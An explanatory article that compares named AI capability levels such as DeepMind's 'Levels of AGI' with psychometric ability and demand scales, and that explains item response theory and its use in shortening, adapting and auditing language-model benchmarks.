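# Measuring AI by ability and demand scales instead of named levels

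## What does a named AI level say, and what does an ability scale say instead?

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence need a way to state what a system can do. (A "system" here is an AI model together with the tools and settings it runs with.) Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems with known answers. The results are percentages, such as one model's 80% on a mathematics contest or another's 62% on a science exam. Two ways to summarize these results are named levels and ability scales. With named levels, an evaluator sorts whole systems into a few ranked classes with labels such as "Competent" or "Expert". Ability scales come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. The evaluator rates each task by how much it demands and each system by how much it can do, using the same scales, and then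 compares the system's abilities with the task's demands.

Named levels and ability scales should be judged mainly by how well they predict whether a system will succeed at a task nobody has tried it on, but ease of use matters too. A minister or a journalist can repeat "Expert" after hearing it once, but nobody can do that with the eighteen numbers that the ability scales discussed below produce.

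### The "Levels of AGI" ladder

The best-known set of named levels comes from a group at Google DeepMind. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out to classify systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) described the framework as gaining popularity.

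The named levels form a grid. Its rows rank systems against people, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Narrow systems are built for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | What it takes | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software, compilers | human workers behind a computer interface (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
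| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
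| 5: Superhuman | outperforms all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

The examples date from 2023, so the last column is a historical record and no guide to the systems of 2026.

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To be placed at a level in the general column, a system must reach that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated them "Emerging AGI" overall.

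The group had good reasons for wanting levels. Debates about AGI had long treated it as a single threshold, which every author put in a different place. Levels let readers compare these rival definitions. On the group's reading, OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, falls near Exceptional, while several older academic ones fall near Competent. The group modeled its levels on the standard ones for driving automation, which gave engineers and policymakers a shared vocabulary for self-driving cars. It also wanted to link specific risks to specific levels, with job displacement becoming likely around Expert and the most extreme dangers around the top two. The group recognized that one level couldn't fully describe a system, so it asked developers to document the mixture of levels each system shows across tasks. Google DeepMind took this idea further in its 2026 cognitive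 framework.

Morris and colleagues don't specify how to decide which level a system has reached. They acknowledge that they haven't settled which tasks count towards generality, what share of them a system must master, or whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. They propose no benchmark, saying that developing one is too complex and needs too many outside perspectives for one paper. They also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools.

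A system's level can depend on what share of tasks counts as "most", which the rule for the grid doesn't specify. In the discussion of testing, the eventual figure is expected to be a very high percentage. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on 60% of tasks and the 50th on 95% of them would be an Expert if "most" means more than half, but only Competent if it means at least nine in ten.

Even narrow systems are hard to place on a level. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* rates AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as superhuman, one level above where Morris and colleagues put it, although Go is a single game with clear winners and losers. Morris and colleagues rate Dall-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. But that level requires reaching the 90th percentile of adults who *can* draw, a much harder test. They add that in ordinary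 use the system may be only Competent, since most users struggle to write good prompts for it. They call their placements approximate and say that unambiguous ones must wait for a standard set of tasks.

### Performance and ability

Even if that set of tasks existed, any summary based on how many of them a system gets right would still have a problem, which psychometrics describes with a pair of terms.

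An item is a single question or problem in a test. Performance here means the share of items a system gets right on a given set, whereas Morris and colleagues use the word for the rows of their ladder. Suppose a system solves 90% of items at difficulty level 2 and 30% of items at level 4. On a test with 80 items at level 2 and 20 at level 4, it will get about 78 of the 100 right. If the mix is reversed, it will get about 42. If the pass mark for a named level were 60%, the system would reach that level on the first test and miss it on the second, even though the system itself had not changed.

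A system's ability is supposed to stay the same when the mix of test items changes. One common convention defines ability as the difficulty at which the system has an even chance of success. In the example, the success rate falls from 90% at level 2 to 30% at level 4, and a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 3.4. Both sets of 100 items give that same 3.4, apart from sampling error, because the mix changes how many items the tester has at each level but not the success rate at that level.

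Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tested Meta's language model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct on nearly 3,800 items whose main demand was knowledge of natural science. It got 62% right, and its ability was measured at 4.3 on a scale whose items range from 0 to 5 and above. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items would lower the average score to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

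The demonstration is a little too easy, since copying an item cannot change the success rate at its level. With new items, the measured ability would stay the same only if the difficulty ratings captured what makes a question hard for the system. If the new level-5 questions were harder than the old ones in some way the ratings missed, the curve would move. The stability of an ability therefore still needs to be tested with new items.

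The gap between performance and ability also explains why a benchmark average is a poor guide to how a model will do on a single question. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics contest. Zhou and colleagues point out that this figure gives no way to tell the model's chances on an easy AIME problem from its chances on a very hard one. *ADeLe*, an account of the same project by Microsoft, one of the institutions behind it, says more generally that benchmark scores neither explain failures nor reliably predict results on new tasks.

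*Nature* published a revised version of the work on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, which keeps the preprint's title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) criticise the radar charts that AI developers often publish for blurring the distinction. Each spoke is usually just an average benchmark score, which will fall if someone swaps in harder questions, but labels such as "reasoning" or "coding" make it look like a measure of ability. Under the supplement's rule, a score counts as a capability only if the evaluation takes the demands or the difficulty of the items into account.

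### What kind of number is a level?

Measurement theory sorts scales by what one may do with their values. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual typology in 1946, and three of its types matter here.

Named levels are ordinal, so they rank Expert above Competent without showing how far apart the two are. The percentiles behind the labels can mislead about the size of these gaps, because they measure the share of people a system outperforms. Expert is 40 percentile points above Competent, and Exceptional is only nine above Expert, yet the second step may well take more skill than the first.

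On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. The zero is arbitrary, so ratios are not meaningful, and 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length in metres or temperature in kelvin, has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

Zhou and colleagues aim for ratio scales, on which an item at level 6 demands twice as much as an item at level 3. Psychologists seldom need this, because no human has zero ability and they are interested in differences between people. A machine, however, can have no computing power at all, which gives a natural zero. The ratings alone don't support a ratio scale, because they come from rubrics (written descriptions of each step, with example items), which yield only ordered whole numbers from 0 to 5. The ratio property depends on how the group chose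 to space the steps. The simplest use of the scales requires much less than a ratio scale.

### Four abilities against four demands

The simplest use of the scales is to compare what an item requires with what a system can do. Each item has a demand profile, a list of numbers for how much of each ability it requires. Each system has an ability profile, a matching list for how much of each ability it has. In a made-up example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) is given an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0).

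| Dimension | System's ability | Item's demand | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The system's ability exceeds the demand on three dimensions but falls two levels short on the second, so it is predicted to fail. The shortfall explains the predicted failure and suggests how to fix it. Raising the second ability to 4 would give the system roughly even odds of success, given how the scale defines ability. Rewriting the item to demand only 1 on the second dimension should let the system succeed without any change to it.

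A single label can hide differences that ability profiles show. Suppose a second system has the abilities (1, 5, 2, 2), and we rate both systems on a ladder that awards a named level for reaching a threshold on most dimensions. Each system reaches 2 on three of the four dimensions, and neither reaches 3 on more than one, so both earn the same label whatever the thresholds are. But their profiles predict that one will fail this item and the other will pass it.

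The documentation Morris and colleagues ask for, with a separate level for each kind of task, would be enough to tell these two systems apart, and such a table is already a rough profile. But named levels rate only systems, not individual problems, so a user who knows that a system is Expert at mathematics has no rating for a particular mathematics problem to compare with that level.

The subtraction in the table is crude. It assumes that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another, and it gives little information when ability and demand are nearly equal. For forecasts, Zhou and colleagues prefer an assessor, a separate model that learns from a system's past results to predict its probability of success from a task's demands.

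### Scoring the predictions

Forecasts of this kind can be good or bad in two respects, and the literature has a measure for each.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a predictor separates successes from failures. It is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For example, suppose a predictor gives four items success probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the system solves the first and third. The predictor correctly orders three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure. It gets the other pair wrong because it gave the failure 0.7 and the success 0.6. Its AUROC is therefore 0.75.

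Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the observed success rate. If a predictor gives ten items a 0.8 probability of success and the system solves six of them, the gap is 0.2. If it gives ten other items a probability of 0.3 and the system solves three, the gap is zero. The calibration error over all twenty items is 0.1.

A predictor can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC. If a system averages 70% on a benchmark, forecasting 0.7 for every item gives excellent calibration, but the AUROC is exactly 0.5 because identical forecasts can't rank the items. Zhou and colleagues make this point against using average accuracy as a predictor. If the system then scores 40% on a new benchmark, the same forecasts are also off by 0.3. The important tests are therefore out-of-distribution tests, which use tasks or whole benchmarks that played no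 part in building the predictor.

A named level on its own, like the average, gives the same forecast for every item. Comparing the profile with that forecast alone would be unfair, because people who use a label also consider the task. A manager who hears "Competent", for example, also forms some idea of how hard the job is. A fair comparison would let the label's user add that judgement, then score both the user's forecasts and the profile's on tasks new to each. Ease of use has no equivalent of AUROC, and depends on what people do with a label or a profile.

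## How does item response theory place systems and tasks on one scale?

Comparing a system's ability with an item's difficulty requires a single scale for both. Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed in the 1960s, builds such a scale from a table of right and wrong answers. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes it as one of the dominant approaches to measurement in education and psychology, and the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS use it. An older approach, classical test theory, rates people by their total score, which, like any measure of performance, depends on the mix of items. Item response theory avoids this problem by giving each item its own parameters.

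### Three models of a single answer

The simplest model comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Each test-taker has one number, an ability, and each item has one number, a difficulty. The probability of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a system's ability equals an item's difficulty, its probability of success is one half. If a system has ability 1 and the item has difficulty 2, ability minus difficulty is −1, so the probability of success is 1 / (1 + 2.72), or 0.27. A system with ability 3 has a probability of 0.73 on the same item. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on any item.

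Plotting the probability of a correct answer against ability gives the item's characteristic curve, which is S-shaped. In the Rasch model, all these curves have the same shape and differ only in their horizontal position, so if one item is harder than another for one system, it is harder for every system.

Real items are less tidy, and in 1968 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published a model with a second number for each item. This is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

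P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

If the item of difficulty 2 has discrimination 2, the weaker system's chance of success falls from 0.27 to 0.12 and the stronger one's rises from 0.73 to 0.88, so the item separates the two systems better.

When items differ in discrimination, their curves can cross. Suppose one item has difficulty 2 and discrimination 2, and another has difficulty 2.5 and discrimination 0.5. A system at ability 1 has a 0.12 chance of success on the first and 0.32 on the second, while a system at ability 4 has 0.98 and 0.68, so the first item is harder for the weaker system but easier for the stronger one. *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) gives a plausible cause: a question may tempt some of the cleverer test-takers into a more complicated answer than the one the tester counts as correct.

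Birnbaum's three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, the chance that a test-taker with almost no ability will still be right. For a multiple-choice question with four options it might be 0.25:

P = floor + (1 − floor) × 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

With discrimination back at 1, the system at ability 1 now has a success probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or 0.45. Even odds now come at an ability of about 1.3, below the item's difficulty of 2. A system at ability 2 would succeed 62.5% of the time.

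Adding parameters lets a model fit the data more closely, but estimating them takes more data. According to *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025), the three-parameter model typically needs larger samples for stable estimates and can be harder to interpret. It needs larger samples partly because an item's floor can be estimated only from test-takers far too weak for the item, and a test may have few of them.

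All three models assume that a single ability accounts for every systematic difference between test-takers. They also assume local independence, which means that once we know a system's ability, its result on one item doesn't help us predict its result on another. Ten questions about one passage can easily violate this second assumption, because a system that misreads the passage will tend to miss all ten.

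### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Evaluators can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate them from a table of results with a row for each system, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. The estimates are the abilities and difficulties that would make this table most probable.

Suppose the difficulties are known. Three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a system solves the first two and misses the third. For any candidate ability, the Rasch model gives the probability of each result, and local independence allows us to multiply these probabilities. The product is 0.27 at ability 0, 0.33 at ability 0.8 and 0.23 at ability 2. It peaks at about 0.8, which is the estimate of the system's ability. In the Rasch model, only the number of right answers matters, so solving any two of these three items would give the same estimate. In the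 two-parameter model, right answers on more discriminating items count for more.

If the abilities were known instead, the same search would give the difficulties. Joint maximum likelihood, which Birnbaum suggested, estimates both at once by maximizing the product over every cell in the table. It can be pictured as a loop that starts with guessed difficulties, estimates the abilities from them, uses those abilities to correct the difficulties, and repeats until the numbers settle. The loop never settles on an ability for a system with a perfect score, because raising the estimate always makes that score more probable. The test can show only that the system's ability is above the range the test can measure.

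Joint estimation also adds an unknown ability with every new test-taker, so on a test of fixed length the difficulty estimates don't settle on the true values, however many people take it. Most testers now prefer marginal maximum likelihood. They treat abilities as draws from a population, often with a bell-shaped distribution, and average over all the abilities a test-taker might have. They estimate the difficulties first and can then estimate each test-taker's ability. Chen and colleagues argue that the joint and marginal methods give similar results when there are many test-takers and many items.

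AI evaluations often have few test-takers and many items, which makes the difficulty estimates less reliable than the ability estimates. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch-type model to 17 language models marking school science answers. When they split the answers in half, the two sets of ability estimates correlated at above 0.99. When they split the language models in half, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at only about 0.79.

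### Arbitrary zeros and shared items

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so every probability stays the same. The answers therefore can't determine where zero lies. They can't determine the unit either, because multiplying all abilities and difficulties by 100 and dividing all discriminations by 100 also leaves every probability unchanged.

The tester has to choose the scale's zero point and unit. The usual form of the Rasch model fixes the unit by setting discrimination to 1. In other models, testers commonly give the test-takers' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of that particular group. This makes the number population-dependent, because if stronger test-takers join the group and the tester recalculates, everyone else's number falls although nobody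 has become less able.

Testing programmes often convert the result to a scale that is easier to read, such as 500 plus 100 times the ability. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (2026), a chapter in a standard textbook of educational measurement, notes that under professional standards, scores should encourage sound interpretations and discourage mistaken ones. Changing the units does not remove the dependence on the group.

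Two tests that different groups have taken will have different zeros, and shared items can link them. Say three items appear on both. On test A their difficulties come out at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and on test B at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. They are the same items, so the constant difference of 1.0 must be the distance between the two zeros. Adding 1.0 to every number on test B puts both tests on one scale, and a system at 0.2 on test B moves to 1.2. (If the shared items were also more spread out on one test than on the other, the tester would rescale the unit first.)

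Another method is to put all the answers into one table, leave blanks where a test-taker did not see an item, and estimate everything together. PISA and TIMSS use such tables because each pupil gets only some of the questions. If the sets of questions overlap enough, the estimates are automatically on one scale.

This depends on the shared items working the same way in both groups. If the third item leaked before test B and its difficulty there dropped to −1.0, the average difference would become 1.5, and everyone on test B would score half a unit too high. Testers therefore watch for items whose difficulty drifts over time. They also look for differential item functioning, where an item works differently for two groups of equal ability. For example, a reading question may be easier for a group that knows its subject better.

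### Which items reveal the most about a system

An item gives the most information about a system's ability when the outcome is most uncertain. In the Rasch model, the standard measure, item information, is P × (1 − P), where P is the system's probability of success. It peaks at 0.25 when P is 0.5. For a system at ability 1, an item of difficulty 1 gives 0.25 units of information, an item of difficulty 2 gives 0.20, and an item of difficulty 5 gives 0.018. One item of difficulty 1 therefore gives about as much information as fourteen items of difficulty 5.

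Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items of difficulty 1 would measure this system with a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items of difficulty 5 would give an error of about 0.75, so even a long test can be imprecise if its items are much too hard for the system.

Information is multiplied by the square of discrimination, so a matched item with discrimination 2 gives 1 unit of information. The gain occurs only when the item's difficulty is close to the system's ability. At difficulty 5, an item with the same discrimination gives only about 0.001, less than a tenth of what the Rasch item gives there. A guessing floor always reduces information, because a right answer may be luck. Adding a floor of 0.25 to the item of difficulty 2 lowers its information from 0.20 to 0.09.

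Adaptive tests use this. The tester first builds a bank of hundreds or thousands of items with known difficulties. After each answer, a computer updates the ability estimate and picks the next item to suit it. The textbook chapter *Item response theory* explains that this method gives a reliable estimate from relatively few items.

### More than one ability

Multidimensional models give each test-taker several abilities. The most common version adds up the contributions of the abilities, then uses the S-curve to turn the sum into a probability. This model is compensatory, because a surplus of one ability can make up for a shortage of another. In a non-compensatory model, a surplus can make up for little or none of the shortage. One simple version calculates a separate probability of meeting each requirement and multiplies these probabilities.

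The difference can be large. Take an item with a difficulty of 2 on each of two abilities, with discrimination 1 throughout.

| System's two abilities | Compensatory (add the gaps) | Non-compensatory (multiply the chances) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

Raising the first ability from 4 to 6 transforms the lopsided system's prospects in the compensatory column and barely changes them in the other.

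A stricter non-compensatory model, DINA, assumes that a test-taker either has or lacks each skill. Those with every skill an item requires succeed unless they slip, and everyone else succeeds only by guessing correctly. With a slip rate of 10% and a guessing rate of 20%, a test-taker with both of two required skills succeeds 90% of the time. Someone with only one succeeds 20% of the time, the same as someone with neither. The four-ability comparison of a system's profile with an item's demands followed the same logic, except that its abilities came in degrees.

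The right kind of model depends on the items. A student who can't read the language of a calculus exam can't make up for it with skill at calculus, but a student who has forgotten a formula may be able to derive it.

Data alone don't determine what the dimensions mean. In the additive model, rotating the ability axes and adjusting the item parameters to match leaves every prediction unchanged, but an axis that looked like "reasoning" might become a blend of reasoning and knowledge. Testers can prevent this by specifying in advance which items draw on which abilities, in a table called a Q-matrix. People fill in the table by judging what the items require. Using a Q-matrix also made it possible to forecast results on new items.

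### Predicting an item nobody has attempted

The models so far can predict some missing results. If a system hasn't tried an item but many others have, the item already has an estimated difficulty, which the model can compare with the system's estimated ability to forecast how it will do. Recommendation services similarly predict a viewer's rating of a film from other people's ratings.

If no system has attempted an item, its column in the table is empty, and any difficulty fits equally well. The evaluator can only assume something like the average difficulty of the old items, so a given system would get the same forecast for every new item, just as it would from a benchmark average.

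In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published a way out, the linear logistic test model. It keeps the Rasch formula but builds each difficulty out of parts:

difficulty of an item = sum over operations of (weight × difficulty of the operation)

An operation is a step that an item requires, such as applying the quotient rule in calculus. Experts read the items and enter the weights in a Q-matrix, commonly 1 if an item needs the operation and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers then estimate the difficulty of each operation from the test-takers' answers. Since a few operations recur across many items, a new item's difficulty can be estimated as soon as an expert has read it.

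Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, analyze 12 reading questions from an English test for PhD applicants in Iran. They defined four operations and estimated their difficulties at −0.18, 0.44, 0.85 and 0.36. The first question required the first and last operations, so its difficulty is their sum, 0.18. None of the 12 questions combined the second and third operations. A new question that did would have a difficulty of 0.44 + 0.85, or about 1.29, and a reader of ability 1 would have a 43% chance of answering it correctly.

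The arithmetic is easy, but the forecast is only as good as the list of operations, and this list was poor. Its difficulties correlated at only 0.58 with those from the ordinary Rasch model, and four arbitrary labels fitted to 12 items could be expected to reach about 0.6 by chance. Fischer had done much better with a calculus test of 29 items and eight rules, which gave a correlation of 0.87 against roughly 0.5 by chance. Later studies that Baghaei and Kubinger describe reached 0.85 on a reasoning puzzle and 0.95 on fraction problems. All these correlations are for items that were used to fit the model, so they show that the operations can account for known difficulties, which is easier than forecasting the difficulty of new items.

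Fischer first set each weight to the number of times an item used a rule, but some rules came out with negative difficulties, as if needing them made a problem easier. He concluded that for someone who has mastered a rule, using it three times is no harder than using it once, so he switched to a weight of one if the item used the rule and zero if it didn't. Kubinger, working on other material, got sensible results with the counts.

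Difficulty can also come from features that experts overlook. Kubinger's list of steps failed to account for the difficulty of questions in a university statistics exam until he added each question's position in the booklet and the length of its text. In a study of multiple-choice reading questions, Embretson and Wetzel found that choosing between the answer options affected difficulty more than the features of the passage did.

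Statistical tests usually reject the model, particularly when researchers apply it to an existing test that was not designed around a theory of the operations its items require. Fischer and Anton Formann replied that statistical tests detect even small misfits in large samples, and that what matters is whether each operation's difficulty stays the same across populations and items. On a Viennese intelligence test, the difficulties were roughly stable. Two of the model's assumptions are harder to defend. One is that the operations' difficulties add up, though operations may interact. The other is that all test-takers use the same operations, though some may solve an item differently.

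The model also gives each system only one ability score. It can predict that a new item will be hard, but it ranks items by difficulty in the same order for every system, so it can't show that a system is strong on one kind of demand and weak on another. To show that, an evaluator needs both demand ratings and scores for several abilities.

### Equal intervals or only an order?

On a Rasch scale, the step from ability 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4, but psychometricians have long disagreed about whether equal steps represent equal differences in ability. This matters in schools where evaluators judge teachers by how much their pupils gain. Ballou (2009) explains in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that unless the test scores form an interval scale, a teacher's rating can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. A claim that one AI model improved more than another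 would have the same problem.

The main argument for equal intervals draws on the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. They showed that two quantities can each be placed on a scale with equal intervals, even if nobody can measure either directly, if their effects on a third quantity add together. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, presented the Rasch model as a special case. In that model, the logarithm of the odds of success is ability minus difficulty.

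The theory also provides checks, the best known of which is double cancellation. Suppose system A does at least as well on item 2 as system B does on item 1, and B does at least as well on item 3 as system C does on item 2. If abilities and difficulties combine by addition, A must do at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 1. A clear violation would be evidence against the scale having equal units.

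In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), the Australian psychologist Joel Michell argued that psychometricians accept that mental attributes are quantities without having done the necessary tests, and then ignore the omission. He called this a pathology of science. Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied that researchers regularly test item response models against data and reject many of them. Each test covers the quantitative assumption together with others, such as a single ability and a particular shape of curve. They saw nothing pathological in that, since scientists rarely if ever test a hypothesis in isolation. Michell answered that he was criticizing psychometricians, not their models, and that a researcher who already had grounds for the other assumptions could test the quantitative one.

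In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) also disputed how much a good fit proves. Test designers routinely discard items that fit badly, and by discarding enough of them they can make a test fit almost any model. Michell also argued that, paradoxically, removing all error from a test would destroy the scale's equal units. Without distractions or slips, each smooth curve would become a step, because a system would solve every item up to its ability and fail every harder one. Such data would put systems and items in order but give no information about the distances between them. Michell therefore suspects that the equal units come from the error.

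Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard error as part of any real test, so a usable model has to include it. They also concede that, if abilities are real, a set of items is extremely unlikely to have the perfectly parallel curves that the Rasch model's additive structure requires, which weakens the conjoint argument. They don't think measurement needs this additive structure, because for them measuring means locating a person on an attribute that exists anyway. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) is similarly moderate, arguing that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint scale but in principle could.

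Even when the Rasch model fits the data perfectly, more than one scale is possible. Michell replaces each ability and difficulty with its exponential, so that success depends on their ratio. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The second gap is now nearly three times the first, although the two were equal before, and every predicted probability stays the same. The psychometrician Susan Embretson, whom Michell quotes, admitted that such attributes have no natural metric. She defended the usual scale on practical grounds, because equal gaps on it always mean equal changes in the log-odds of success. This is a sound reason to use the scale, but it doesn't show that ability itself comes in equal units.

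Michell would need a psychological theory of why one item requires exactly two or three times as much ability as another to be persuaded, and no such theory existed when he wrote. His demand applies directly to the ratio scales that Zhou and colleagues want for AI. Fischer's model looks like a step towards meeting that demand, since it specifies the components that are supposed to add up to an item's difficulty.

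Direct checks need a lot of data because random error in the answers can hide a violation or look like one. Ballou considers the additive condition difficult to confirm. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a Bayesian method that allows for this error and tried it on a reading test designed to have equal intervals. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* examines how such checks perform with 250 and 1,000 test-takers, while Cong and colleagues had only 17.

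The dispute matters less for forecasting than for claims about progress. Stretching one part of the scale, and redrawing the characteristic curves to match, leaves every probability of success unchanged, so a forecaster's AUROC and calibration error stay the same. But it changes how a model's gain this year compares with its gain last year.

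## Does item response theory work when the test-takers are AI models?

Item response theory needs only a table of right and wrong answers, and AI evaluations produce many such tables. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) treat each AI method as a person and each task, such as a single video game, as an item.

Some of the first work on language tasks relied on human answers. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) asked people whether one sentence follows from another, then fitted an item response model to their replies. They found that up to 31% of the existing test set was useless for building a scale, though standard scoring would have counted those items the same as the rest.

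When AI models take a test, some items turn out to have negative discrimination, which means the chance of success falls as ability rises. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination −1, a system at ability −1 has a 73% chance of success, while a system at ability 1 has only a 27% chance. A wrong answer key can cause this, because strong systems give the correct answer and are marked wrong, while weak ones sometimes give the incorrect answer listed in the key. An item response model can therefore help to audit a benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses one to find likely labelling errors and ambiguous questions. Somebody still has to read the flagged items, because a sound question can also mislead the strongest systems.

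Many items distinguish poorly, or not at all, between strong and weak systems. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Their method doesn't allow negative discriminations, and it gave a discrimination of zero to 58 of the 100 questions on college mathematics, compared with 5 of the 193 on high school government and politics. Most of their records came from language models that had to pick an option without writing out their working, which may be why the mathematics questions separated the models so poorly.

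### Shorter tests

The main practical use of item response theory in AI has been to shorten benchmarks. Running one language model through HELM, a large collection of tests, could cost more than $10,000.

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used the published results of 395 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that averaged six benchmarks. They fitted an item response model with several abilities, which gave each item a difficulty and a separate discrimination for each ability. They then grouped each benchmark's items into 100 clusters, using these numbers as coordinates, and kept the item nearest the centre of each cluster. A new system answers only those 100 items per benchmark, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its cluster. For example, if three clusters held 50%, 30% and 20% of a benchmark and a system solved only the items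 from the first and third, its estimated score would be 70%.

The fitted model also gives a second estimate. It uses the system's answers to the selected items to estimate its abilities, then calculates the probability that the system would succeed on each item it hasn't tried. The final estimate combines both estimates. On MMLU, estimates from 100 questions were within about 2 percentage points of the full score on average, even for language models newer than those used in the fit.

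In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used results from more than 5,000 language models to cut the same six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858. They removed items that nearly every system solved and items on which success was unrelated to the total score. They then fitted a single ability for each benchmark, divided its range into bands, and picked the most informative item in each band. The short test reproduced the individual benchmark scores with a typical error of 1.24 points and the overall average with an error of 0.58. Part of this accuracy came from pooling results across benchmarks, because results on one help to predict the score on another.

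Choosing items carefully helped less than these figures suggest. Kipnis and colleagues also drew 10,000 random sets of 858 items, and the best of them had an error of 0.80. They drew their test systems at random from the same leaderboard, so the result is little evidence about later generations of systems. Zhang, Guo and colleagues, in *SparseEval*, have since treated choosing representative items as an optimization problem.

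All these methods predict a system's score on a benchmark whose items earlier systems have already attempted. These predictions save money, but a buyer learns little from them about how a system will handle a new kind of task.

### Tests that adapt to the system

A fixed short test has to cover both weak and strong systems, so many of its items are too easy or too hard for any one system. In a Rasch test of 100 items with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3, the average item gives about 0.12 units of information about a system at ability 2, while a perfectly matched item gives 0.25. An adaptive test that always found a matching item would need about 48 items for the same precision. A real one would need a few more, because its first items are chosen before the system's ability is known.

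Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, argue that AI evaluators should use adaptive tests. Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built one for language models. They rate each item by how much information it gives at the system's current estimated ability. Items with flat curves, which even some strong systems fail, give little information. Takayama and Shimizu's review of the field describes two later projects. ATLAS, an adaptive test from 2026, reportedly uses substantially fewer items without losing precision, and Zheng, Jiang and colleagues studied an adaptive medical exam with simulations and 38 language models.

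Adaptive testing has drawbacks. When Polo and colleagues tried a preliminary version on MMLU, their estimates improved, but the program took over five minutes to run, compared with a few seconds for their fixed test. A more basic problem is that two systems may answer entirely different questions, so their percentages of correct answers can't be compared. Comparing their estimated abilities instead requires item parameters that are right for both systems, and those parameters come from whichever systems took the items earlier. Adaptive testing also can't help if every item in the bank is too easy for a system.

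### Difficulty from the text of an item

Estimating an item's difficulty from its text would remove the need for earlier results. Fischer's linear logistic test model estimated difficulty from steps that experts identified by hand, and researchers now look for features that a computer can extract.

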